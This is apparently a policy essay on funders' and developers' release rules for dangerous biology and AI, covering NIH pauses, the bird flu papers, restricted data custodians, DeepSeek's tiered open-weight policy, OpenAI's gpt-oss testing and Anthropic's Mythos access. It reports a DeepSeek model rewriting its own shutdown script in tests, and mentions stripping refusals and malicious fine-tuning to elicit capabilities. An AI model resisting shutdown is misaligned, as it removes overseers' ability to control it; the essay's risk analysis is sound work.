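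The suspension has continued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency has published its own requirements and the federal board exists. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the board. Its deadline for the requirements is 120 days in one passage, which ended on 17 November, and 180 days in another. Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for the requirements in its list of rule changes, which includes an NIH notice from 16 November.

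Forty projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, have been on hold since 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve altering a pathogen. If they are right, the pause fails the test of necessity for those projects, because reviewing the experiments individually would have prevented as much harm. Like the wartime secrecy orders on patents, the suspension has been much harder to lift than it was to impose.

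Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Its wording leaves room for either outcome. The policy prohibits projects with a "substantial risk" of a listed result and subjects projects to review if experts would expect such a result with "non-trivial likelihood". It does not define "substantial risk", so researchers cannot tell where review ends and prohibition begins. A footnote says that potential medical benefits should also be weighed, but does not specify whether a large benefit could allow a risky project to proceed.

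Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also opposed it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society warned that closing broadly defined areas of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, and that its strategy chief preferred spending on safer laboratories and training.

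The older system of listing pathogens was easier to apply because researchers could check whether an organism was on the list, but it missed dangerous work on unlisted organisms. Policymakers face the same choice with AI. A threshold of computing power is easy to check but soon becomes outdated. A general test of danger can cover new kinds of models, but people are left unsure how to interpret it.

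### Models outside the rules

The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, universities to oversee computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy prohibits funding for purely computational research only when it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. Researchers may otherwise use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents. If they propose to make one of the designs in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply.

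*White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) notes that the White House will set up a group to monitor research combining AI and biology. Monitoring gives the funder no say over whether a team publishes a model's weights.

One can reasonably argue that the rule should apply only to laboratory work, because a design cannot infect anyone and rules on software could restrict a lot of harmless research. But the rule covers the grant holder who trained the model, and the person who later uses it to make something may have no grant. By then the model may be free to download, and it is too late for the funder to attach a condition.

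On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters for dangerous sequences, including orders from customers without federal grants. Harvard Medical School gives the deadline as 13 July 2027.

A privately funded laboratory can still buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, therefore calls for a law covering every supplier. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can charge less without it. The organisation also points out that a future president could revise the policy.

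This gap would be much larger in AI, where private companies pay for the most capable models. A grant condition could still cover many university teams, including some skilled enough to copy a company's work. It could also apply to gifts of computing power. Google gave the Brown University students free computing when they were copying GPT-2, and could have asked for a release plan in return.

### What AI funders require

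The strictest release condition that a major funder has placed on AI models protects privacy. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) applies to researchers who train generative models on the agency's restricted collections of human genetic data. They may share a model or its weights only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved to use the data. They must delete the model when the project ends, unless NIH renews the project.

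NIH reasons that a model can memorise some of its training data, and that someone with the weights may be able to extract it. The agency therefore treats the weights as a product of the data, under the same restrictions. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued two months later, called the limit a temporary pause and asked for technical ways to prevent leaks. The pause lasts until NIH issues guidance on sharing such models, but the agency set no date for doing so.

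The restriction suits its purpose, since a laboratory can't recall weights that contain a patient's data once it has released them. It is harder to show that the restriction is necessary in every case. A laboratory could test a model for leaks before releasing it, train it with methods that limit memorisation, or offer hosted access and block suspicious requests. NIH's rule applies whether or not a model leaks. It also makes results hard to check, because a laboratory that deletes its model on time no longer has it to show anyone who later doubts the results.

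NIH (2025) has since drafted a broader policy on restricted data, which lists 11 types of human data that would need protection, including genetic data, health records and images of faces. Repositories would have to verify each requester's identity and review each request, rather than grant access on registration alone. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked for controls based on risk instead of fixed data types, and for explicit support for reproducible AI work inside restricted systems. The second request would partly solve the problem of checking restricted models, since outsiders could examine a model without taking a copy. NIH was still considering the draft in November, according to Harvard Medical School.

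Stanford University has tried a grant condition that covers harm to society more generally. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. The institute first chose the projects it wanted to fund. Each team then wrote a short statement describing its project's main risks to society and how the team would reduce them, and a panel of academics from different fields responded. Teams could receive the money only after completing this process.

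Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated the review's first year and its 41 proposals in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Dual use was among the four problems the panel raised most often, along with harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who took part in the evaluation, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

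These results are better than those of the NeurIPS impact statements, probably because of the timing. A team that has not started can still choose a different dataset or plan a limited release, while a researcher with a finished paper mainly wants it accepted. But the evaluation relied on researchers' self-reports, had no comparison group, and did not track what the teams released, so the effect on disclosure is unknown. A panel of colleagues who want a project to go ahead may also find it hard to insist on an unwelcome change.

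No major AI funder appears to require its grant holders to match the openness of a model to its risk of misuse. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme comes fairly close. It asks applicants in every field whether others could misuse their results, can send a proposal for a security review, and can mark a project's reports as sensitive. Other funding pushes grant holders towards openness. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for scientists.

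In NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello recommend basing access to a tool on how dangerous it is, and balancing security against fair access for researchers. They interviewed more than 20 specialists and address their advice to funders as well as developers and hosting services. A funder could adopt their recommendation by asking for a release plan with each application and covering the cost of restricted access. Without that money, a small laboratory would probably publish either everything or nothing.

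### Open unless classified

A Cold War directive limits how US funders can restrict what their researchers publish. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities, and some wanted to restrict unclassified papers. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in 1985. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and it may impose no other restriction unless a statute provides for one. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

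This rule has the advantage of a clear boundary. Classification follows formal procedures and requires an official to take responsibility, whereas an agency can extend an informal category of "sensitive" research a little at a time. Foreign students and staff can work on an unclassified project without security clearance. Universities often refuse contracts that give a sponsor control over publication, partly because accepting them can bring the work under export controls.

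The rule is much less helpful when a mostly harmless paper contains a dangerous section. Full publication may reveal too much, and classification would keep the paper from most of the scientists who could use it. Any restriction short of classification depends on voluntary agreement or on terms that researchers accept with their grant. The 2026 policy uses grant terms when it allows a risk plan to limit the sharing of information. It also stresses the importance of sharing results, but does not explain how its limits fit with the 1985 directive.

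### The bird flu papers

Two research groups tested this arrangement in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with NIH funding, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

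The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not force the journals to do this. The editor of *Science* was willing to consider the request if the government made a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

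Laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted those details so they could check whether viruses in the wild were changing in similar ways, and vaccine researchers wanted them for testing their products. Many of these scientists worked in Asian countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. The December recommendation depended on somebody getting the details to them, but no organisation was responsible for doing so.

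The government could not easily share the details with only selected recipients. Classification would have shut out most of the intended recipients and had little force over work already done in a Dutch laboratory. If an agency held the details as unclassified documents, members of the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Sending them only to selected foreigners could also have required export licences.

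No one had agreed on who would qualify, either. Somebody would have had to check the identity and purpose of applicants from dozens of countries, decide how they must store the material, and respond if one of them passed it on. Governments that had handed over virus samples would also have resented having to apply for the results. Countries had recently ended a long dispute at the World Health Organization (WHO) over sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them.

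In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of flu specialists, journal representatives and officials in Geneva. They concluded that setting up a system to distribute the redacted details would take too long, and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Flu researchers had already agreed to stop similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The advisory board met again at the end of March and considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

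The missing system was only one reason for the reversal. The researchers had explained their results more clearly, and most of the board thought the revised papers would not immediately help someone do harm. The board had also heard more about the benefits for monitoring the virus. Nobody can tell whether it would have kept to its first recommendation if a trusted organisation had been ready to distribute the details. But without one, the realistic choice was to publish the details to everyone or keep them from people trying to prevent a pandemic.

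The review also came very late, after Fouchier had described the work at a conference and editors and reviewers had read the manuscripts. The government issued its first dual-use policy on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, and funders have tried ever since to find such projects before the experiments begin.

### A restricted dataset held by a third party

Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues had solved some of these problems in advance when they published a study in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to screen for potentially dangerous orders. The team found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some of this software missed. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

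The team treated the problem like a software flaw. It privately told the suppliers and the developers of the screening software, helped them improve their products, and then published the finding. Microsoft's list of contributors to the project includes staff from the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and the screening company Aclid. The updated software worked much better but still missed some of the altered sequences, so publishing all the data might have helped someone exploit the remaining gap.

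The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, keeps the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers by how much harm they could do, from fairly safe summaries to the working software. Researchers apply for access by giving their identity, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project, and those it approves sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

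Microsoft, which led the study, paid for the system by giving IBBIS an endowment. The agreement allows IBBIS to make material public when it is no longer dangerous. It also provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

| | Bird flu papers | DNA screening study |
|---|---|---|
| When the authors planned for restriction | After they had submitted the papers | Before publication |
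| Who needed the details | Flu laboratories and health agencies in many countries | Mainly DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity researchers |
| Who keeps the details | Nobody agreed to | IBBIS |
| Who approves access | Never settled | An expert committee at IBBIS |
| Who pays | Never settled | Microsoft, through an endowment |
| Outcome | Both papers published in full | Public paper, with restricted data and code |

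A private organisation avoids several of the obstacles from 2012. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to IBBIS, and no government has to classify anything. The restriction was voluntary, which NSDD-189 does not prevent. An endowment is better than annual payments, because the restricted material will need a custodian long after the project has ended.

The arrangement's independence is less certain. IBBIS employs Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, and the company that led the work funds IBBIS for this purpose. A scientist who wants the data to challenge the study must therefore apply to an organisation with an interest in the result. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated a critic unfairly, but allowing applicants to appeal to outsiders would be a simple precaution. The confidentiality agreements should also leave users free to publish any errors they find.

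No public count of applications, approvals or refusals seems to exist. Without one, nobody can tell whether the system gives researchers what they need or merely makes the restriction look more acceptable. A yearly report could give the number of requests in each tier, the time taken to answer them, the reasons for refusals and the publications that resulted, without revealing sensitive material.

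It was also a relatively easy case, because most of those who could fix the problem were identifiable companies, and many had joined the project. A new model that thousands of laboratories want to use would bring far more applications, from people who are harder to check. IBBIS cannot retrieve a file from somebody who breaks the agreement, so the highest tier is safest when approved users work with the material on IBBIS's own computers, or when very few people receive it.

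### Grading biological data by risk

The IBBIS system covers the results of one study. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a much broader system in "Biological data governance in an age of AI", published in *Science* in early 2026. They would assign biological data to Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on laboratory safety levels. More dangerous data would have stricter access controls, while data that add little risk would stay open.

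AI developers increasingly leave dangerous material out of training data. The team behind Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Tse and colleagues recommend this defence for open models generally, but it fails if a skilled user can download the excluded data and train the model on them.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this proposal with Carter and Butchello's framework and finds that both address the same problem, one by controlling data and the other by controlling finished tools. The two could be used together. Controls on data apply earlier and affect every model that someone might train, while controls on tools can be adjusted to what a particular model turns out to do.

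Nobody has settled how much data the levels would need to cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI asks whether it would be enough to control data linked to human pathogens, or whether models could learn dangerous skills from a wider range of biology. A narrow system might fail to prevent a dangerous model, while a broad one would burden thousands of scientists whose work has nothing to do with disease. A team with secure computers could help answer the question by training models with and without a type of data and measuring how much their dangerous skills change.

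Yassif would focus restrictions on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. This is sensible because the added risk comes from new measurements that nobody can yet download. Restricting old data that people have already copied would inconvenience honest researchers and have little effect on anyone else.

An emergency would be the hardest test of the idea. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia author who admires both proposals, examines how the data levels would have worked in early 2020. Scientists publicly posted the new coronavirus's genome on 10 January, and vaccine developers were working from it within days. Health authorities and test makers around the world needed it at the same time, and nobody could have listed them all in advance.

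Grading is also least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when nobody knows how dangerous the organism is. Assessing new data before releasing them may take too long, but restricting them after release will not recover the copies already made. The best compromise is probably to release genome sequences from an outbreak immediately and apply the levels to large laboratory studies, which take months anyway. Whoever runs the system would need to write that exemption before the next outbreak, because officials under pressure tend to be cautious.

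Restrictions would affect some scientists more than others. A laboratory in a poorer country might contribute samples and then lack the secure computers it needs to qualify for access to the resulting data. This resembles the grievance behind the flu dispute at the WHO. In a related objection to NIH's draft, AMIA asked the agency not to impose detailed security standards that institutions with few resources would struggle to meet.

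The strongest reply to these objections is that a good system could make more data available than there is now. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC 2026) argues that US biological data are scattered across many repositories, even though the National Science Foundation has long required a data management plan with every grant application. It wants the government to build shared systems with tiered access, so that agencies can safely combine data they would otherwise keep apart. The data management plans did not prevent the scattering, and AI funders could easily make a similar mistake by requiring a release plan without providing anywhere to put the restricted parts.

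Combining the data would also make it more valuable to thieves, and one organisation's decisions would affect many more researchers. Governments, which have so far put more effort into rules for grant holders, would mainly pay for the infrastructure.

NIH has not adopted this kind of grading. Its draft policy on restricted data applies only to data from or about people, and the criteria for adding other data concern consent, stigma and the chance of identifying someone. If NIH adopts the draft unchanged, the policy will require protection for a patient's genome but not for a large dataset on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour.

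## DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

Grant conditions do not apply to companies that train the most capable AI models with their own money. The developers of those models often write the main rule on what to release themselves. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that lets anyone download its models, published such a rule in a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The company had never before specified when it would withhold a model's weights.

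DeepSeek also restated its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and let users keep their data on their own machines. According to 赵 (2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*), the company wants to preserve those benefits while managing the risks, and does not treat openness itself as a danger.

On 4 December the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website. The article, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), relies on copies that other people had saved and gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been revising the policy, dropping it or only moving the file.

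### Two channels and three tiers

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the policy. DeepSeek offers hosted access through its website and API, and publishes model weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. Each channel requires separate approval, so a model approved for hosted access does not automatically qualify for open release.

The policy covers four areas of risk:

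- cyberattacks on a large scale
- chemical and biological weapons, if the model makes them easier to design, obtain or use
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that affects many people or a few powerful ones
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel make the risk acceptable. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. The absence of that tendency is less reassuring for open weights, because a criminal can train it back in. It still matters for loss of control, since most users run a model without modifying it.

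When a developer hosts a model, filters on its servers check requests and answers. Someone who downloads the weights does not get these filters, so DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without them. A recent assessment of DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 suggests how much difference the filters can make. DeepSeek commissioned it from the safety organisation Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

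DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, a completed test without server safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
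| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of danger that a model should not reach, whatever other models can do. DeepSeek took its five red lines, which span the four areas, from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines each red line by where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all precautions.

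DeepSeek ignores a model's overall ranking when it assigns tiers. This is sensible, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best free tool for breaking into computers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### Why the tiers compare models with each other

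The tiers depend on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do:

Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

Suppose criminals use the best free model to steal $50 million a year. If a company then releases a slightly weaker model, they have no reason to switch, so the release adds almost no harm. If the company instead releases a stronger model, the criminals all switch to it and steal $65 million a year. The marginal risk of the release is the extra $15 million, although they use the new model to steal all $65 million.

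OpenAI reasoned in the same way when it released the mid-sized GPT-2 in 2019, and DeepSeek has made that reasoning a standing rule. An L1 model is no more useful to someone who wants to misuse it than the models they can already download. An L2 model is more useful than those, but customers of closed models already have something stronger, so the L2 model's dangers should be partly familiar. An L3 model could give anyone an ability that even the leading companies have offered only on their own servers or not at all.

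A test score is an imperfect guide to how much risk a release adds. A weaker model that runs on a laptop may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that needs a rack of expensive chips. A cheap model could also let many more people attempt the same crime. Under the tiers, both the laptop model and the cheap model would normally count as L1.

The tests can also be too imprecise to distinguish between levels. On a test with 200 questions, a score of about 60% has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so chance alone could outweigh a gap as small as the 1.2 points between OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and its best closed model. This matters most when open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, because L2 then becomes very narrow and a small error could put a model that belongs in L3 into L1, which has the lightest requirements.

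### A baseline that moves

To illustrate what happens when other companies release models, suppose a test rates models' ability to carry out cyberattacks from 0 to 100. The strongest open-weight model scores 50, the best closed model scores 70, and experts put the red line at 80.

Suppose DeepSeek has a new L2 model that scores 60, and the ethics committee holds it back because the precautions are not ready. A month later, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 61. DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and the company can release it after an ordinary assessment, even though it is no safer than before. If the competitor's model had scored exactly 60, DeepSeek's would have stayed in L2, because a tie counts as L2, but the argument for holding it back would have been almost as weak as it is against a score of 61.

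The drop is correct by the logic of marginal risk. Criminals can now download the competitor's model, so withholding DeepSeek's protects few people and denies researchers a useful tool. But if every developer follows the same rule, the least careful one decides what all the others may publish. A company that wants to release a risky model also has less reason to finish its precautions when it could wait for another company to release one first.

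The boundary with L3 also moves, but with less justification. If DeepSeek's model scores 72 and the best closed model scores 70, DeepSeek's model is in L3, but it falls to L2 when a closed developer launches a model that scores 76. That launch somewhat reduces the marginal risk of DeepSeek's model, because some people will get around any filters on the closed model and defenders can use it to prepare. But it reduces the risk much less than an equally capable open release would, because criminals can't download the closed model, and its developer may filter and monitor its use and cut off abusers.

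A different problem arises when every developer releases small improvements. In the next table, DeepSeek and several competitors take turns releasing open models, each six points better than the last, while closed models improve at the same pace.

| Release | Strongest open model before | Best closed model | New open model | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
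| 1 | 50 | 70 | 56 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 56 | 76 | 62 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 62 | 82 | 68 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 68 | 88 | 74 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 74 | 94 | 80 | 6 | 30 |

All five models are in L2. A committee that considered a six-point increase tolerable would approve every one of them, although it might well have refused a single jump from 50 to 80. Small steps let defenders fix weaknesses between releases, which is also the argument for staged release. But comparing a model with the previous one does not show whether defenders have fixed them.

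OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss shows how one company's release can become another's baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models, including DeepSeek's R1, and treated the small difference as a reason to release it. DeepSeek's earlier openness made OpenAI's release look safer. Under the new policy, DeepSeek will in turn compare its models with whatever OpenAI and others have released.

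### How far the red lines help

DeepSeek can reply that it also uses red lines, which don't move when competitors release new models. In the table, the first four releases are below 80 and the fifth reaches 80, so a red-line analysis should stop the fifth even though it adds no more than the others did.

The company also requires its evaluators to record each danger's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its source, the release's marginal contribution, and the cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution could reveal danger that builds up over a long series of small steps. 程's account does not cover where the count starts or how large a cumulative contribution would stop a release.

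The policy has a larger gap at L1, where DeepSeek does not require a red-line analysis. Suppose the committee refuses to release the fifth model because it scores 80, and then a company without such a policy publishes one that scores 82. DeepSeek's model would now be in L1, so the analysis that stopped it would no longer be required. The tiers would not prevent its release, although the company's general promise not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable still might.

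DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring a red-line analysis of any model that comes near a red line, whatever its tier. This would take little work, because most L1 models would be far below any red line. It would not settle whether DeepSeek should withhold a model when a more dangerous one is free to download. Withholding it might achieve little by itself, but a second dangerous model may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and websites would find it harder to remove two models than one. No company can solve this problem through its own policy, because the danger comes from developers' combined actions.

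The red lines also depend on judgment. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has set no numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full margin analyses. If a model scored 74 against a red line of 80, outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek would consider a six-point margin enough. The margin has to allow for errors in the test and for improvements others make after release. Better software around the model could raise its score from 74 to 81 within a year, and DeepSeek could no longer recall it.

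Other AI companies' policies are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' published policies, and all of them got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. With red lines this vague, the comparison with other models will probably decide most cases, because it is much easier to apply.

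### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

How a company tests a model matters as much as the risk threshold it sets for release. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled misuser could make it. Its researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used exercises that require breaking into a computer to find hidden text.

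OpenAI then found that the altered models performed worse than its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy for both areas. Compared with other companies' open models, gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly, but it was not a substantial advance. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

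OpenAI thus asked the same two questions as DeepSeek: whether the model was too dangerous in itself, and whether it added much to what was already available. Under DeepSeek's scheme, gpt-oss would probably have been rated L2 for biology, slightly ahead of the open models and behind a closed one.

DeepSeek's test appears to be easier to pass. According to the Chinese press, the company tests the model with its server filters switched off, which is how an ordinary user would run a downloaded copy. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests stays in place. A model that could answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions might refuse half of those and score 30. If the strongest open model scores 40, the new model looks like L1, but it would be L2 once somebody removed the refusals, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2.

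DeepSeek may do more than these accounts describe. Malicious fine-tuning is also expensive, and a small developer could not repeat what OpenAI did for every release. But removing the refusals is much cheaper, and any company that can train a leading model can afford it. For the comparison to be fair, DeepSeek would then need to remove the refusals from the reference model too.

Even OpenAI's method measures only what its own staff could achieve in 2025. A better training method discovered in 2026 would work on every copy of gpt-oss that people had kept.

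### Tiered schemes from outside the company

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse and colleagues, avoids part of the baseline problem. Its zones depend on how much risk society can absorb, so a careless release by a competitor would not automatically move a model from red to yellow. It also calls for the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI tried. Concordia AI helped write both this framework and the source of DeepSeek's red lines, so DeepSeek could adopt the stricter test without changing its general approach.

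An absolute limit addresses the actual danger, but it is hard to apply consistently because two honest people could disagree about what society can absorb. DeepSeek's comparisons are easy to check, since people are much less likely to disagree about which of two models scores higher, but they can allow too much. The two methods work best together, provided that the absolute limit applies at every tier.

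*Beyond the Binary* proposes that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ widely between developers and countries, and found no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. They want outside institutions and experts to help define the thresholds, and public bodies to turn safety standards into policy and prepare society for misuse.

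Under current company policies, each developer can choose its own tests, reference models and red lines. A shared threshold would address this weakness. If an outside body maintained the list of reference models and their scores, a company could not place itself in L1 by choosing a convenient comparison. The body would need to update the list quickly, since a single release can change a tier, and it would need secure access to closed models.

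### What holds DeepSeek to its policy

DeepSeek wrote the policy and can change it, subject to any legal duties. A committee of at least seven people, including a chair and two vice-chairs, approves L2 and L3 models. Its members come from management and from the company's security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. According to the English summary in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee may invite outside experts when necessary but does not have to.

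DeepSeek has also promised to keep the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result. But the committee includes people whose teams build and sell the models, and it reviews major changes to the policy as well as individual releases. Navaie's proposal for such a committee requires an outside expert and lets anyone appeal. DeepSeek could easily add an outside member with a vote.

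The most useful promise may be that each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model, name the risks it covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for the decision. Outsiders would easily notice if this statement were missing. They could also test part of it, because they can download both the new model and the strongest earlier one and run the comparison themselves.

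This check comes after the release, when a mistake can't be undone, and it works only for models that DeepSeek publishes. If DeepSeek withholds a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model was in L3 or the company preferred to sell access to it. The policy would be more convincing if DeepSeek also issued a short statement for each model it withholds, naming the tier and the area of risk.

Some of these doubts appeared in the first press coverage. 刘 wrote that it remained to be seen whether companies would keep their own safety promises, especially when those conflicted with commercial interests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends a public log of changes with the reasons for each. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. The reported removal of DeepSeek's document after one day illustrates this difficulty.

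DeepSeek's record gives some grounds for caution. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company appeared to have done no safety testing before it released its V3.2 model in December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. Both judgments came before Concordia's assessment in November and the new policy, so they don't show whether DeepSeek has changed since. The first good evidence of that will be what it does with a model that reaches L2.

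### Other open-weight developers

Several of DeepSeek's competitors already have rules of their own, though it is too early to expect any to have copied a policy that is two days old. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all released open weights. The list predates DeepSeek's policy and includes no developer from mainland China, though Z.AI has since released GLM-5.3 in stages.

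A company can publish a policy without showing how it applied the policy, as Meta did with its 2025 releases. DeepSeek's requirement to explain each decision in the model card would be an improvement if the company follows it.

Alibaba and Tencent, by contrast, recently announced that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to lower the risk of publishing the weights, according to 观察者网. This lets them keep releasing models, and the precaution applies to every copy. It also makes the models less useful to engineers who look for flaws in their own systems. The precaution will last longer if the companies leave out hacking knowledge during training than if they only teach the finished model not to use it.

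Government pressure could make such rules more common. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that China would force its developers to be less open, but Webster noted in August 2026, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the open releases had continued. As long as they continue, a developer with no release policy can raise the baseline for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's own tiers will then allow it to follow.

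## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for defenders, and when delay helps

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release publicly can still share it with the people who protect computer systems. This defender-first window gives them time to fix the flaws the model could exploit before everyone else gets the capability. It resembles an embargo in software security, but defenders receive a tool for finding flaws rather than a report of one flaw. Anthropic opened the best-known window in April 2026 for a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

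### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

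The defenders with early access used the model through Anthropic's servers or those of three cloud companies, and none of them received the weights. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | It announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
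| 9 June | It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic lets security teams apply for three levels of access |

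### What the partners fixed

The first flaws fixed included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

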